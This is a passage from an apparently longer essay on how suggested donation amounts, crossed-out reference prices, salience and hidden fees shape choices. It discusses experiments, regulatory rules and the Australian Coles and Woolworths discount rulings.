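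The remaining part of the model, norms, includes what the person asking will think of the gift. Edwards and List describe several ways this could work. In one, naming $20 makes larger gifts look generous and smaller ones look stingy, so giving $100 becomes more satisfying than before. In another, people worry about giving an embarrassingly small amount but don't know how small is too small, and a caller who names $20 has in effect told them that $20 is fine.

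The phone results fit the second explanation better. Far fewer people pledged more than $20, which would be odd if the suggestion had made large gifts more satisfying, but makes sense if some people in the other group had offered $50 to be safe. Less uncertainty could also explain why more people pledged, since someone unsure what to offer may find it easier to say no. Edwards and List do not claim that their experiment can separate these explanations, although they find it more plausible that donors respond to the caller's standards than to society's.

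A suggested amount may also influence donors without giving them any information. When the caller suggested $20.03, they explained that the three cents came from the graduation year and had nothing to do with the university's needs. Pledges in that group were at least as close to the suggested figure as in the $20 group. But this shows only that people will go along with a few meaningless cents, because the $20 part of the request may still have been informative.

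*Do Donation Ceilings Increase Contributions?* (Cochard, Peterle and Tisserand, 2025) reports a small laboratory experiment in France that compared suggesting an amount with setting a maximum. In it, 210 people received €10 each for filling in a questionnaire and were then invited to donate some of it to a food charity. The average donation was €1.07 when the screen gave no number beyond the €10 limit, €1.45 when it suggested €6, and €1.46 when it said that people could give at most €6. Only the ceiling had a statistically significant effect, though the two results are almost identical. A ceiling doesn't recommend an amount, so a number seems able to raise gifts without being advice, although it may still give people an idea of what counts as generous.

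How much a donor should infer from a suggested amount depends on who suggests it. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (2015), Altmann, Falk and Grunewald had people guess whether a set of nine cards contained more red or black cards. Another participant, who had some information about the cards, chose which answer would be the default. The default matched that participant's information in 98 per cent of cases when both sides wanted the same outcome, 75 per cent when their interests partly diverged, and 56 per cent when they conflicted. The guessers adjusted to this imperfectly. They accepted 90, 74 and 58 per cent of defaults respectively, and when interests conflicted, those with middling information followed the default too often and lost money.

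A charity and its donors are probably closest to the middle case. Both want the cause to do well, but the charity has no particular reason to care what else the donor could do with €50. Donors seem to understand that someone chose the number for a purpose. *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), the published version of the card study, reports a representative survey in which consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic. A donor who sees the €50 this way can give it less weight, as long as they notice it and have some idea how far the charity's interests differ from their own.

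### When refusing is awkward

The pressure account, which focuses on how hard it is to refuse, suits a request from a person better than a number on a screen. When a student from their old university calls and asks for twenty dollars, a graduate who doesn't want to give has to say no to a person waiting for an answer. Naming a sum also makes a small gift awkward, because €5 would satisfy an open request but is mostly a refusal when the request was for €50.

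More people pledged on the phone when the caller named an amount, which is what we would expect if naming one made refusal harder. But many of them promised to send a cheque, so people who agreed only to end an awkward call could avoid paying later. If the $20 request worked mainly through embarrassment, more of the resulting pledges should have gone unpaid. Slightly fewer did, though the difference could be due to chance. Among pledges above $20, 29 per cent went unpaid when the caller had named no amount, and none did when the caller had asked for $20. This is evidence against strong pressure, but it doesn't rule out a milder kind, since people may keep a promise they felt pushed into making.

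On a website, nobody is waiting for the donor to decide. The donor can replace €50 with €5 in a second, and the charity's staff will probably never think about it. Even so, slightly fewer visitors gave when the form showed €50, though chance alone would produce a drop at least as large about 8 times in 100. If changing the number were completely painless, nobody would have a reason to leave because of it. Perhaps some people felt that €10 would look stingy next to €50 and preferred to give nothing. Others may have concluded that the charity had no use for €10, which would be a mistaken inference rather than a response to pressure.

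Cochard and colleagues point out that donors may find suggestions directive or even manipulative, and may react against them. They propose ceilings as a gentler alternative. But their participants sat behind partitions and answered anonymously on a tablet, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a suggestion feels when somebody is watching.

The clearest case of pressure in this literature hardly depends on the suggested amount. Bovens discusses a trial at the London branch of Deutsche Bank in which the chief executive wrote to employees by name to suggest that they donate to particular charities. The messages worked well, but Bovens objects that chief executives decide on raises and promotions and have no business pressing employees about matters outside work. An employee has something to lose by refusing, whatever sum the message mentions. The donor at home with the €50 form has almost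 nothing to lose, so the pressure account gives only a weak reason to call that form manipulative. The reason is stronger if a collector stands at the door with the same form on a tablet and watches the donor delete the 50.

### Amounts chosen for one donor

The experiments so far mostly showed many people the same number. A charity with donor records can suggest a different amount to each donor. In an earlier version of Reiley and Samek's study, *How Do Suggested Donations Affect Charitable Gifts?* (2015), public broadcasters used a simple form of this, scaling some members' suggested amounts to their last gift. Companies now sell software that predicts each donor's next gift and bases the suggested amounts on it.

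GiveCampus, which runs online fundraising for American schools and universities, uses predictive models to suggest donation amounts. *Using Predictive Modeling to Optimize Ask Amounts and Unlock Donor Potential* (Firn, 2026), a white paper for its customers, describes the aim as anchoring donors "near the upper end of their capacity" while leaving them free to choose. The models use past gifts, demographic data, wealth indicators and people's behaviour as they browse donation forms. Schools can set the tool to "conservative", "neutral" or "aggressive", depending on how hard they want to push for larger gifts.

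Firn gives the example of an imaginary donor, John, who is willing to give between $125 and $175. A standard form offers him $50, $100, $250 and $500, and he settles for $100 because it is the nearest convenient option. The personalised form offers $150, $200, $300 and $500, and he gives $150. Firn presents the second form as a better expression of John's generosity, which is fair in this example because $150 is within the range he had in mind. But $150 is also the lowest amount on the form, so if the model had overestimated how much he was willing to give, all the suggested amounts would have been too high.

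In GiveCampus's own figures for the second half of 2025, 11 per cent of donors who saw personalised amounts gave less than last time, compared with about 25 per cent of those who saw a standard list. About 38 per cent of the personalised group gave more, compared with 35 per cent of the standard group. GiveCampus did not assign donors to the forms at random, and the personalised forms often also greeted people by name, so Firn says the figures do not prove cause and effect.

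There is better evidence that personalisation could work. Athey and colleagues used machine learning on their PayPal data to decide which donors should see the lower amount and which the higher, and found that this could ease the trade-off between raising more money and attracting more donors. Castro and Rodilitz, in *Optimal Design of Default Donations*, use a mathematical model in which a suggested amount can pull smaller gifts up and larger gifts down. In their model, a charity that can divide its donors finely enough does best to show each group a single amount, and one that can't should offer a longer list. For one set of experimental data, the model predicts that the best list would raise over 3 per cent more.

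Showing everyone €50 raises some gifts and lowers others, which is largely why totals on betterplace.org stayed flat. A charity that knows roughly what each person would give can show them a slightly higher number, which still raises gifts but loses much less from lowered ones. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding that an anchor works best within the range of what people would actually pay, since a model can estimate that range for a single donor.

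Donors also learn less about the cause from a personalised number. Everyone can see a uniform €50, so donors can discuss it with each other, and a journalist can check whether it matches the usual gift or the price of a blanket. A figure calculated from one person's past gifts and apparent wealth mostly contains information about that person, who may still take it for the usual gift. The graduation-year request was personal too, but the caller explained the connection. Few donors could guess that a list starting at $150 is based on their own browsing and giving history.

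Personalisation can also be considerate. It can spare a student a request for €200, and it may help people who would like to be more generous but never get round to it. Bovens sees no loss of autonomy for these donors. Bovens is troubled, however, by the case of people who had no wish to give more, did so because of the layout, and afterwards decided that they must be generous, even if they end up content. A model trained on gifts cannot easily distinguish the two groups, because both give the larger amount and neither asks for the money back. And a charity that asks for the most someone could afford may be asking for much more than they wanted to give.

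GoFundMe Pro, which sells fundraising software, tested highlighting one of the suggested amounts, chosen with the help of its "Intelligent Ask Amount" tool. *Highlighting a suggested amount increases donations*, which uses the company's own data, reports 0.7 per cent more completed donations and 1.3 per cent more money. The company believes the highlight helps donors understand what amount is typical or would have an impact, and it is now adding a tag with the word "suggested". If the tool tailors the amount to each donor, donors can't learn from the tag what other people give.

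## Reference prices

A crossed-out €80 on a coat is a claim that the shop used to charge €80. Unlike a charity's request for €50, that claim can be false, and the shop's records show whether it charged €80 and for how long. Legislators and judges have therefore had to decide what shoppers take a crossed-out price to mean, and when that meaning is false.

### What the old price can tell a shopper

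An old price can be evidence of quality. Someone who knows little about wool can reason that the shop knows its stock, so a coat marked down from €80 to €60 is probably better than one that always sold for €60. The inference is stronger if people bought the coat at €80. If nobody did, the shop may simply have asked too much.

The old price can also be evidence that looking further will not pay. It makes sense to try another shop when:

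chance of finding the coat cheaper × saving if she does > cost of the trip

Suppose a trip to another shop costs a shopper €5 in time and bus fares, and she would save €20 if the coat were cheaper there. If the tag showed only €60, she might put the chance of that at one in two. Her expected saving would be €10, so the trip would be worth making. If a crossed-out €80 persuades her that €60 is unusually low, she might put the chance at one in ten. Her expected saving falls to €2, so she buys the coat where she is. The crossed-out price can discourage waiting in much the same way, since a temporary cut is a reason to buy today.

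*Distortion of Price Discount*, a study of how people read sale prices, credits Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker (1988) with finding that a higher regular price makes shoppers see less benefit in further search. This makes a false regular price especially harmful, because a shopper who believes it sees less reason to keep looking for the prices that would show it is false.

### Pleasure in the bargain

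People also like getting a bargain, whatever they conclude about the coat. *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (Thaler, 1985) illustrates the opposite feeling with a woman who paid $185 a month towards a shared flat, then found out the total rent was $235, so her flatmate was paying only $50. The room was presumably worth $185 to her, since she took it, but she still felt cheated.

Thaler explains this by splitting the value of a purchase in two. Acquisition utility depends on what the good is worth to the buyer compared with its price. Transaction utility depends only on how the price compares with a reference price, which is the price the buyer expects or thinks fair. In simplified form:

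value of buying = *v*(worth to the buyer − price) + *v*(reference price − price)

The function *v* converts gains and losses of money into satisfaction, and a loss changes satisfaction more than a gain of the same size. "Worth to the buyer" is the amount of money she would like as much as getting the coat for free.

The shopper first thought the coat was worth €50, then raised her estimate to €56 after treating the crossed-out €80 as weak evidence of its value. For simplicity, suppose each euro gained counts as one point and each euro lost as two. Without the crossed-out price, she would expect to pay about €60, so buying the coat at €60 would lose her €10 on its value and gain her nothing on the deal. Her total would be −20, and she wouldn't buy it. With the crossed-out price, she loses only €4 on the coat's value, which counts as −8 points. If she also accepts €80 as the normal price, she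 gains 20 points from the deal. Her total is then +12, and she buys a coat that she values at less than its price.

In this example, 12 of the 32 points come from her higher opinion of the coat and 20 from the bargain. She would still buy if she took the normal price to be anything above €68, rather than the full €80. In a footnote, Thaler lets the bargain term have its own weight. A weight of zero gives the standard economic model, and a weight above one describes what he calls "pathological bargain hunters". This shopper buys at any weight above 0.4.

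A shop has only limited control over a customer's reference price. Thaler thinks that price depends mostly on fairness, which depends largely on the seller's costs. But a shopper who doesn't know what a coat costs to make or import has little to judge by except the number on the tag.

One could defend the tag for letting a buyer enjoy having paid €60 for an €80 coat, and that seems right as long as the shop really used to charge €80. The tag then gives her pleasure and harms no one. The coat will keep her warm whatever the old price was, but her pleasure depends on believing it was €80, and she would probably feel cheated if she learned that it wasn't.

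### Experiments and sales data

*Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (2013) lists earlier findings that reference prices change what people think the fair, normal, average and lowest market prices are, how much they expect to save, and whether they intend to buy. The list also includes one study of actual sales, from 1994.

Reference prices can influence people even when they find them hard to believe. Urbany and his co-authors compared plausible and exaggerated reference prices in simulated shopping tasks. The exaggerated prices made an offer look better, although people were more sceptical of them. *Consumer evaluation of reference price advertisements* describes two later experiments, each with twelve conditions. Information about other prices influenced people's judgments only when the reference price was plausible. But the level of the reference price changed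 how good the deal seemed and whether people meant to keep searching, even when it was implausible or highly implausible.

An exaggerated reference price can raise people's estimates as much as a moderate one even if they mostly disbelieve it, unless they dismiss it altogether, so the effect need not mean that they are gullible. In the weighted-average model of anchoring, the shopper gave the €80 a weight of 0.2 and moved from €50 to €56. If the tag had shown €200, she might have trusted it much less and given it a weight of only 0.05, but her estimate would still have risen to 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 200 = €57.50. *Reference prices in retail advertisements* reports two experiments in which the effect also depended on people's "need for cognition", roughly how much they enjoy thinking things through.

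Most of this evidence concerns what people say about advertisements. The marketing researcher Donald Ngwe instead studied purchases at a fashion company's outlet stores, where goods carried list prices that the company had rarely or never charged. Adding a dollar to the list price raised the chance of a purchase about as much as cutting the real price by about 75 cents. If the same were true of the coat, printing €100 instead of €80 would sell as many extra coats as a €15 price cut. But Ngwe used one company's sales records, not a randomised experiment. Better goods tend to have higher list prices, and although he tried to allow for quality, shoppers may still have been responding partly to it.

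### When an old price is a false claim

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (16 CFR Part 233) explain how the general ban on deceptive advertising applies to discounts. A seller may compare its price with an earlier one, even if nobody paid the earlier price, as long as it offered the product at that earlier price openly, in good faith, recently and for a fairly long time.

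The guides give the example of John Doe, who normally sells a fountain pen for $7.50. Doe raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting to sell hardly any, and then advertises the pens as reduced from $10 to $7.50. Both numbers are accurate, since Doe did ask $10, but customers will wrongly think that $7.50 is less than the pens usually cost.

The American guides don't specify how long a shop must have charged a price before advertising a cut from it, but European Union law does set a period for comparison. Under Article 6a of Directive 98/6/EC, which has applied since 2022, a shop that announces a price cut must state its prior price, generally the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days. Doe's trick would fail under this rule because his lowest recent price was $7.50.

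The European rule is easy to check, but it blocks some honest comparisons. Suppose the shop sold the coat for €80 all winter, except for one weekend three weeks ago when it charged €58. It cannot now advertise €60 as a cut from €80, even though €80 was the usual price. A shop can also satisfy the rule by charging an inflated price for 31 days before the cut, though general consumer law may still prohibit this.

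In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice closed a gap in the rule. A German consumer association had sued the supermarket chain Aldi Süd (case C-330/23) over a leaflet that advertised fruit as reduced from the most recent price and gave the lowest price of the last 30 days separately. The court ruled that a shop must calculate the advertised reduction itself from the 30-day low. So the coat shop can't measure "−25%" from last week's €80 and print it in large type, where shoppers will notice it first, even if it puts last month's €60 underneath.

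### Coles and Woolworths

The fullest recent discussion of what an old price implies comes from Australia. In 2024 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths. Together they sell nearly two thirds of the country's groceries, according to Reuters' *Australian supermarket Woolworths misled consumers over discounts, court finds* (2026).

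The case against Coles covered 245 products in its "Down Down" promotion between February 2022 and May 2023. According to *Court finds that Coles misled customers over Down Down claims*, by the ACCC, the regulator alleged that Coles raised prices by at least 15 per cent for a short time, then "reduced" them to at or above their original level. Most of the red and white tickets showed the temporary price as the "Was" price, with its month and year.

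The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2026) sets out the price history of a sample of twelve products. Three of them show the pattern, in Australian dollars:

| Product | Price before the rise | "Was" price | Promotional price | Change from "Was" price | Change from price before the rise | Time at "Was" price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
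| Baby formula | $18.00 | $24.00 | $21.00 | −12.5% | +16.7% | 23 days |
| Dog food | $4.50 | $5.50 | $4.50 | −18.2% | none | 28 days |
| Cola, 2 litres | $2.75 | $4.40 | $3.50 | −20.5% | +27.3% | 1 day, then six weeks of multi-buys and specials |

Under the European rule, Coles could not have announced a reduction on any of the three, because it had charged the promotional price or less for each within the previous 30 days.

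Coles argued that people doing their weekly shopping do not analyse price tickets. The judge, Michael O'Bryan, largely agreed. He thought the vast majority of shoppers would have had no conscious belief about how long Coles had charged the "Was" price, only an intuitive sense that the discount was genuine. But he also held that a discount is genuine only if the old price was an ordinary one that had lasted for a reasonable period. The tickets therefore implied that the "Was" price had lasted that long, even to shoppers who never thought about it.

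The next issue was whether that message was false. The ACCC wanted the court to ignore Coles's costs, since shoppers knew nothing about them. O'Bryan replied that the truth of a claim does not depend on what its audience knows, so he considered all the facts. Most of them favoured Coles. Suppliers had raised their prices. The "Was" prices generally matched the suppliers' recommended prices, and Coles sold the products at those prices in commercial quantities. He found that Coles had not picked artificially high prices to make the discounts look bigger.

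The "Was" prices had typically lasted only four weeks, sometimes less. O'Bryan decided that twelve weeks would have been enough. He noted that prices of packaged groceries were fairly stable, and that Coles's own policy had required twelve weeks until March 2022. He also reasoned that an ordinary shopper would still believe in the discount if told that the old price had lasted twelve weeks, but not if told of a much shorter period. On 14 May 2026 he found 13 of the 14 tickets misleading. He called the issues "finely balanced" and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the period.

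The ruling protects shoppers less than it may seem to. The ACCC complained that Coles's prices "were not down; they were up". O'Bryan found this rhetorically attractive but irrelevant, because a "Was" ticket compares the current price only with the "Was" price. If Coles had sold the baby formula for $24 for twelve weeks, it could have used the same ticket when it cut the price to $21, even though parents would still have been paying $3 more than before the rise.

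The judgment also gives sales data for Arnott's Shapes, a multipack of crackers whose price went from $5.00 to $6.50, and then to $5.50 with a "Was $6.50" ticket. Daily sales were higher at $5.50 than at $6.50, roughly in proportion to the difference in price, which would mean an increase of about 18 per cent. The lower price and the ticket were introduced at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the ticket. Still, there is no sign in these figures of the large effect that Ngwe's would suggest.

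On 4 December 2026 the same judge, O'Bryan, ruled against Woolworths over its "Prices Dropped" promotion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026) rests on the same ground, that the products had not been sold at the earlier price for a reasonable period. The case concerned 266 products, and he found all twelve tickets he examined misleading. Morningstar's *Woolworths Shares Fall After Court Says It Misled Consumers on Pricing* (2026) reports that he again considered the price rises commercially reasonable.

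Rulings on penalties in both cases will follow in 2027, and neither company has decided whether to appeal, according to *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* (Fels, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$50 million per breach. Fels, a former ACCC chair, expects each company to pay a very large sum.

The two cases also show how competition can weaken a company's own standards. According to *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts* (Taylor, 2026), Woolworths's policy as of March 2020 required a product to stay at the old price for eight to twelve weeks before a "Prices Dropped" discount. Woolworths relaxed the policy in January and September 2022, under commercial and competitive pressure. Coles relaxed its own policy in March 2022, and O'Bryan found that Coles was responding to Woolworths. So there is reason to worry that competitors will copy a misleading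 tag.

A court can find that a ticket was misleading without finding that the company deceived anyone, since deception requires intent. The Australian court asked what ordinary shoppers would understand from the ticket and whether that was true. John Doe raises the price of the pens to fool people. Coles, by contrast, passed on real cost increases and followed a written policy intended to keep its discounts genuine, although it did plan the "Was" price as a temporary step towards the promotion. One could reasonably call the result careless or self-serving without calling it a lie.

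### Recommended prices

Suppose the shop never charged €80, and the tag instead reads "Recommended price €80, our price €60". If the manufacturer does recommend €80, the statement is true and may even be informative. A Coles manager testified that suppliers research their recommended prices carefully and set the same one for every retailer, and that these prices were generally competitive.

But suppose that every shop in town sells the coat for about €60. Shoppers who conclude from the tag that €80 is the going rate then have a false belief. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, advertising a reduction from a list price may mislead when few sales happen at that price, because many people think a list price is what a product generally sells for. The EU's 30-day rule covers only the seller's own earlier prices, so a court would have to rely on the general ban on misleading practices.

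So the shop asserts nothing false, but it may imply something false. This depends on the audience more than it does with a former price. A regular buyer of mattresses or perfume may know that nobody pays the recommended price and ignore it, while a first-time buyer may not know this.

### True prices that held only briefly

The coat shop did charge €80 until last week, so nothing on the tag is false. The obvious inference is that €60 is less than the coat usually costs. This is true if the shop had charged €80 all winter, but false if it had charged €80 for only three weeks after a year at €60.

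Most real cases fall between these, and the right period depends on the goods. O'Bryan limited his twelve-week period to packaged groceries with stable prices. A winter coat may be sold for only four months, and its price usually falls during that time, so a shopper who learned that the coat had been priced at €80 for six weeks might still think the discount genuine.

Even if a shop always meant to lower a price, that doesn't settle whether the higher price was artificial. The ACCC relied heavily on the fact that Coles had planned its "Was" prices as temporary. O'Bryan answered that supermarkets alternate between full prices and specials all the time, and that a price is not artificial just because it is temporary.

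More disclosure would help if it told shoppers how long the old price had applied. Coles's tickets gave a month when Coles charged the old price, such as "June 2022", but not how long it did so. A ticket that read "€80 for the last three weeks, €60 before that" would not lead shoppers to a false conclusion. It would also make the offer look like much less of a bargain, which is presumably why shops don't print it.

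### Tickets without an old price, and expensive neighbours

O'Bryan found that one of the fourteen Coles tickets was not misleading. It advertised a can of dog food at $4.50 with the usual colours and the words "Down Down", but no "Was" price. He held that shoppers would understand only that Coles was promoting the price as low. Without a "Was" price, there was no particular discount that could be false. A shop can therefore avoid the legal problem by removing the reference price, while keeping the colours and slogan that give shoppers the impression of a bargain.

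A very expensive item on display is another kind of reference point. A shop might hang a €300 coat next to an €80 one with no crossed-out price, mainly to make €80 look modest. In a well-known example, the American kitchen shop Williams-Sonoma reportedly almost doubled its sales of a $275 bread maker after putting a larger model beside it, priced more than 50 per cent higher. The story does not show why. Customers may have used the higher price as an anchor, preferred the cheaper of two similar machines, or simply noticed bread makers more once there were two.

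The experimental evidence that I would want for this practice is thin, and what there is does not all point the same way.

 

*Experiments Testing the Effectiveness of Purposeful Anchoring on Reference Price* (Crompton and Jeong, 2019) reports three laboratory experiments with students on prices for public leisure services. In the first two, only some of the expensive decoys and relevant numbers shifted the price students had in mind. In the third, numbers unrelated to the service had no effect. That differs from the case of two coats on the same rail, which are clearly related.

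The shop asserts nothing false by displaying the €300 coat, provided it would sell the coat at that price. A shopper might infer that the shop stocks it because some people buy it, which would be false if the shop expected to sell none. But this inference is weak, and €80 can seem cheap by comparison without it. John Doe also named a price at which he expected few sales, but he then used it to tell customers that they were saving $2.50. The coat shop makes no such claim about the €80 coat. To object, a court would have to look at the shop's motive, because another shop could display the same two coats side by side hoping to sell both.

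## How emphasis changes the weight an attribute gets

Shoppers may mind the price of an €80 coat less when it hangs beside a €300 one, even though the €80 coat has not changed. Someone choosing a coat trades off warmth, looks and price, and whichever of these stands out tends to count for more. Economists describe this as giving an attribute more weight.

A seller can make an attribute stand out through contrast, highlighting or timing. Contrast depends on the other options, so the shop changes it by choosing what else to hang on the rail. Highlighting uses type, colour or wording, as with the bold battery row in the laptop table. Timing means showing some attributes first and others, such as the fees on a concert ticket, only when people have nearly decided.

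Emphasizing one attribute takes attention away from others. In *The Economics of Attention*, a review of research in psychology and economics, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2025) define attention as giving a scarce mental resource to some tasks "to the exclusion of others". They add that people are often unaware of what their perception has filtered out, and so see no need to correct for it.

People look longer at things they already care about, so a link between attention and choice doesn't prove that attention affects choice. Pachur and colleagues tested whether it does in 2018 by varying how long people saw the possible gains and losses of a gamble. In their 2022 review, Bordalo and colleagues take the results as evidence that attention to losses makes people choose as if losses mattered more.

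### A formula for contrast

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, set out a model of how contrast affects a purchase. The buyer compares each attribute of a product with the average for that attribute among the options. If the product's value is *x* and the average is *y*, then:

salience = |*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*)

A difference stands out more when it is large in proportion to the numbers being compared, so a $10 gap between two prices is more noticeable when both prices are low. People seem to think this way. They are more willing to travel ten minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 jacket.

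The more salient attribute keeps its full weight, and the buyer multiplies the other one by δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, salience makes no difference. If δ is close to 0, the buyer ignores everything except the salient attribute. (The full model also rescales the weights so that their total stays the same, which does not affect the choices below.)

The main example is a choice between two wines. The buyer values the quality of a French syrah at $30 and that of an Australian shiraz at $20. In a shop the syrah costs $20 and the shiraz $10, and in a restaurant they cost $60 and $50. Quality minus price is $10 for both wines in the shop and −$30 for both in the restaurant, so a buyer who weighed quality and price equally would have no preference in either place.

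The average quality is 25 in both places, while the average price is 15 in the shop and 55 in the restaurant. With δ at 0.5, the sums are:

| Wine | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: syrah | 5/55 = 0.09 | 5/35 = 0.14 | 0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5 |
| Shop: shiraz | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/25 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0 |
| Restaurant: syrah | 5/55 = 0.09 | 5/115 = 0.04 | 30 − 0.5 × 60 = 0 |
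| Restaurant: shiraz | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/105 = 0.05 | 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −5 |

The same buyer takes the cheaper wine in the shop, because price is salient there, and the more expensive one in the restaurant, where quality is salient instead.

Because the wines are tied, any δ below 1 produces this switch, and the buyer in the shop loses nothing by it. Without a tie, the switch can leave the buyer worse off. Suppose the syrah were worth $38 to the buyer. In the shop, its value would exceed its price by $18, compared with $10 for the shiraz. But price would still be slightly more salient than quality, so the syrah would score 0.5 × 38 − 20 = −1, and the buyer would choose the shiraz and lose $8 of value.

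Both wines in the restaurant example also cost $30 more than they are worth, so a diner who gave the price its full weight would order water. At a δ of 0.5, the diner is indifferent between the syrah and ordering nothing, and at a lower δ the diner prefers the syrah. Salience can therefore lead people to buy something they would otherwise have refused, as well as to choose one product over another.

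The model also offers an explanation of the €300 coat. Suppose the wine shop adds a third bottle that is worth $30 to the buyer and costs $30. The average price rises to $20, the same as the syrah's, so the syrah's price no longer stands out, but its quality is still above average. The syrah now scores 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, while the shiraz still scores 0. The buyer therefore switches to the syrah, even if nobody buys the third bottle.

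In this model, adding a bad deal to a set of products usually helps the better, more expensive one among the rest. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 1995 survey by Heath and Chatterjee that found the same asymmetry in experiments. If they are right, the €300 coat should help the €80 coat compete with a €40 one, but an overpriced €50 coat would do little to help the €40 coat.

Economists disagree about how contrast between options affects the weight an attribute gets. Kőszegi and Szeidl proposed in 2013 that people give too much weight to the attribute on which the options differ most. Bushong and colleagues proposed the opposite in 2021, arguing that a wide range makes any given difference look small. Both ideas have some experimental support, so a retailer would be wise to test how adding a row or a laptop to a comparison table affects shoppers' choices.

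### The same fact in other words

Wording can change what stands out even when the options stay the same. In 1988 Levin and Gaeth asked people to rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rated the "lean" beef as better tasting and less greasy. The difference shrank when they tasted the beef, presumably because they could then judge by taste as well as by the label.

The best-known medical example is a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients in 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. For surgery, that meant 90 per cent surviving the operation or 10 per cent dying from it. Only 18 per cent chose radiation when the figures described survival, but 44 per cent did when they described deaths. The wording affected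 doctors at least as much as patients.

The salience formula gives a possible reason. For deaths during treatment, surgery's figure is 10 and the average of the two treatments is 5, so the salience is 5/15, or 0.33. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Patients out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation | Salience for surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 | 0.10 |
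| Dead after treatment | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Dead after five years | 66 | 78 | 0.04 |

Surgery's long-term advantage stands out most when the figures describe survival, and the operation's immediate risk stands out most when they describe deaths. This fits the direction of the result, but it comes from applying the formula after the result was known. Bordalo and colleagues themselves explain framing by prominence, in that a description that mentions deaths makes people think about deaths. Patients may also infer something from a doctor's choice of words.

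The 26-point gap means that the wording determined the choice for at least a quarter of the people in the study. Some of them must have chosen a treatment that suited them less well under one description or the other, but the gap doesn't show which description led to the better choice.

### Sales tax on the shelf

In most American shops, the price on the shelf leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account anyway. For three weeks in 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. Each tag repeated the usual price and gave the total with the 7.375 per cent tax. The store's managers expected to lose sales, so they kept the experiment away from their most important products.

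Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6 per cent compared with other toiletries in the same store and with the same products in two other stores. To judge whether this is a large fall, one has to know how buyers respond to an ordinary price rise. For these products, a 1 per cent rise cut sales by about 1.59 per cent. The share of the tax that shoppers normally take into account is therefore:

θ = 1 − 7.6 / (1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35

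If shoppers had already been counting the whole tax, the tags would have made no difference and θ would be 1. If they had been ignoring it, sales would have fallen by nearly 12 per cent and θ would be 0. An estimate of 0.35 means people respond to a 10 per cent tax as they would to a 3.5 per cent price rise.

The main reason seems to be that customers did not think of the tax when they looked at the shelf, even though they knew about it. Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 customers entering the store. Three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products.

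Some shoppers probably learned about the tax from the tags, though, while others were just reminded of it. A comment also called *Salience and taxation* (2012) points out that 20 per cent of the customers in the survey wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed. It calculates that correcting such mistakes accounts for 31 per cent of the fall in sales. But sales of the untagged toiletries nearby did not change significantly, and sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags came down. Neither would be likely if many shoppers had learned that toiletries carry tax.

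Three weeks in one store provide limited evidence, and the 750 new tags may have put people off for reasons unrelated to tax, so the researchers also studied beer. American states charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the shelf price, and most add a sales tax at the till. The researchers used changes in both taxes between 1970 and 2003 to estimate that a 1 per cent price increase from excise tax cut beer consumption by 0.87 per cent, while the same increase from sales tax cut it by only 0.20 per cent. The gap remained after they accounted for sales tax also making many other goods more expensive, and it had not closed after three years.

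### Ticket fees at the checkout

Online sellers can show a low price first and add compulsory fees later, a practice known as drip pricing. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on StubHub, a resale website for concert and sports tickets. In August 2015, the site randomly divided several million American visitors into two groups. One saw prices with all fees included from the start. The other saw only the sellers' prices until the checkout page, where StubHub added a fee of about 15 per cent.

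Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21 per cent more over the experiment and were 14.1 per cent more likely to buy something. Those who bought also spent 5.4 per cent more on average and were more likely to sit in the front rows. Because the fee was a percentage, hiding it made the price difference between a cheap seat and a good one look smaller than it was. Lynch and Ariely found something similar in a laboratory experiment in 2000, in which people bought better wine if the prices appeared only at the checkout.

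Everyone on StubHub saw the full price before paying. People shown the fees late were about 45 per cent less likely than the others to complete the purchase once they reached the checkout, but so many more of them reached it that the late fees still raised sales. Some buyers may have felt that the seats were already theirs, or not wanted to start the search again.

Experience reduced the effect only a little. Showing fees late still raised spending by about 15 per cent among people who had recently visited the site at least ten times. These visitors had probably seen the fees before, but people who expect a fee may still not add it to each of fifty prices on a screen.

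The effects may be smaller on other websites. Blake and colleagues cite a study of 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain that hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. Someone buying a cinema ticket usually has one film in mind and can easily reconsider, while a StubHub customer has to compare many seats without seeing their true prices.

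StubHub had shown full prices since January 2014, while competitors such as Ticketmaster did not. After the experiment, it switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. A company that shows full prices when its rivals do not looks about 15 per cent more expensive than they do, which is a strong argument for requiring all sellers to show full prices.

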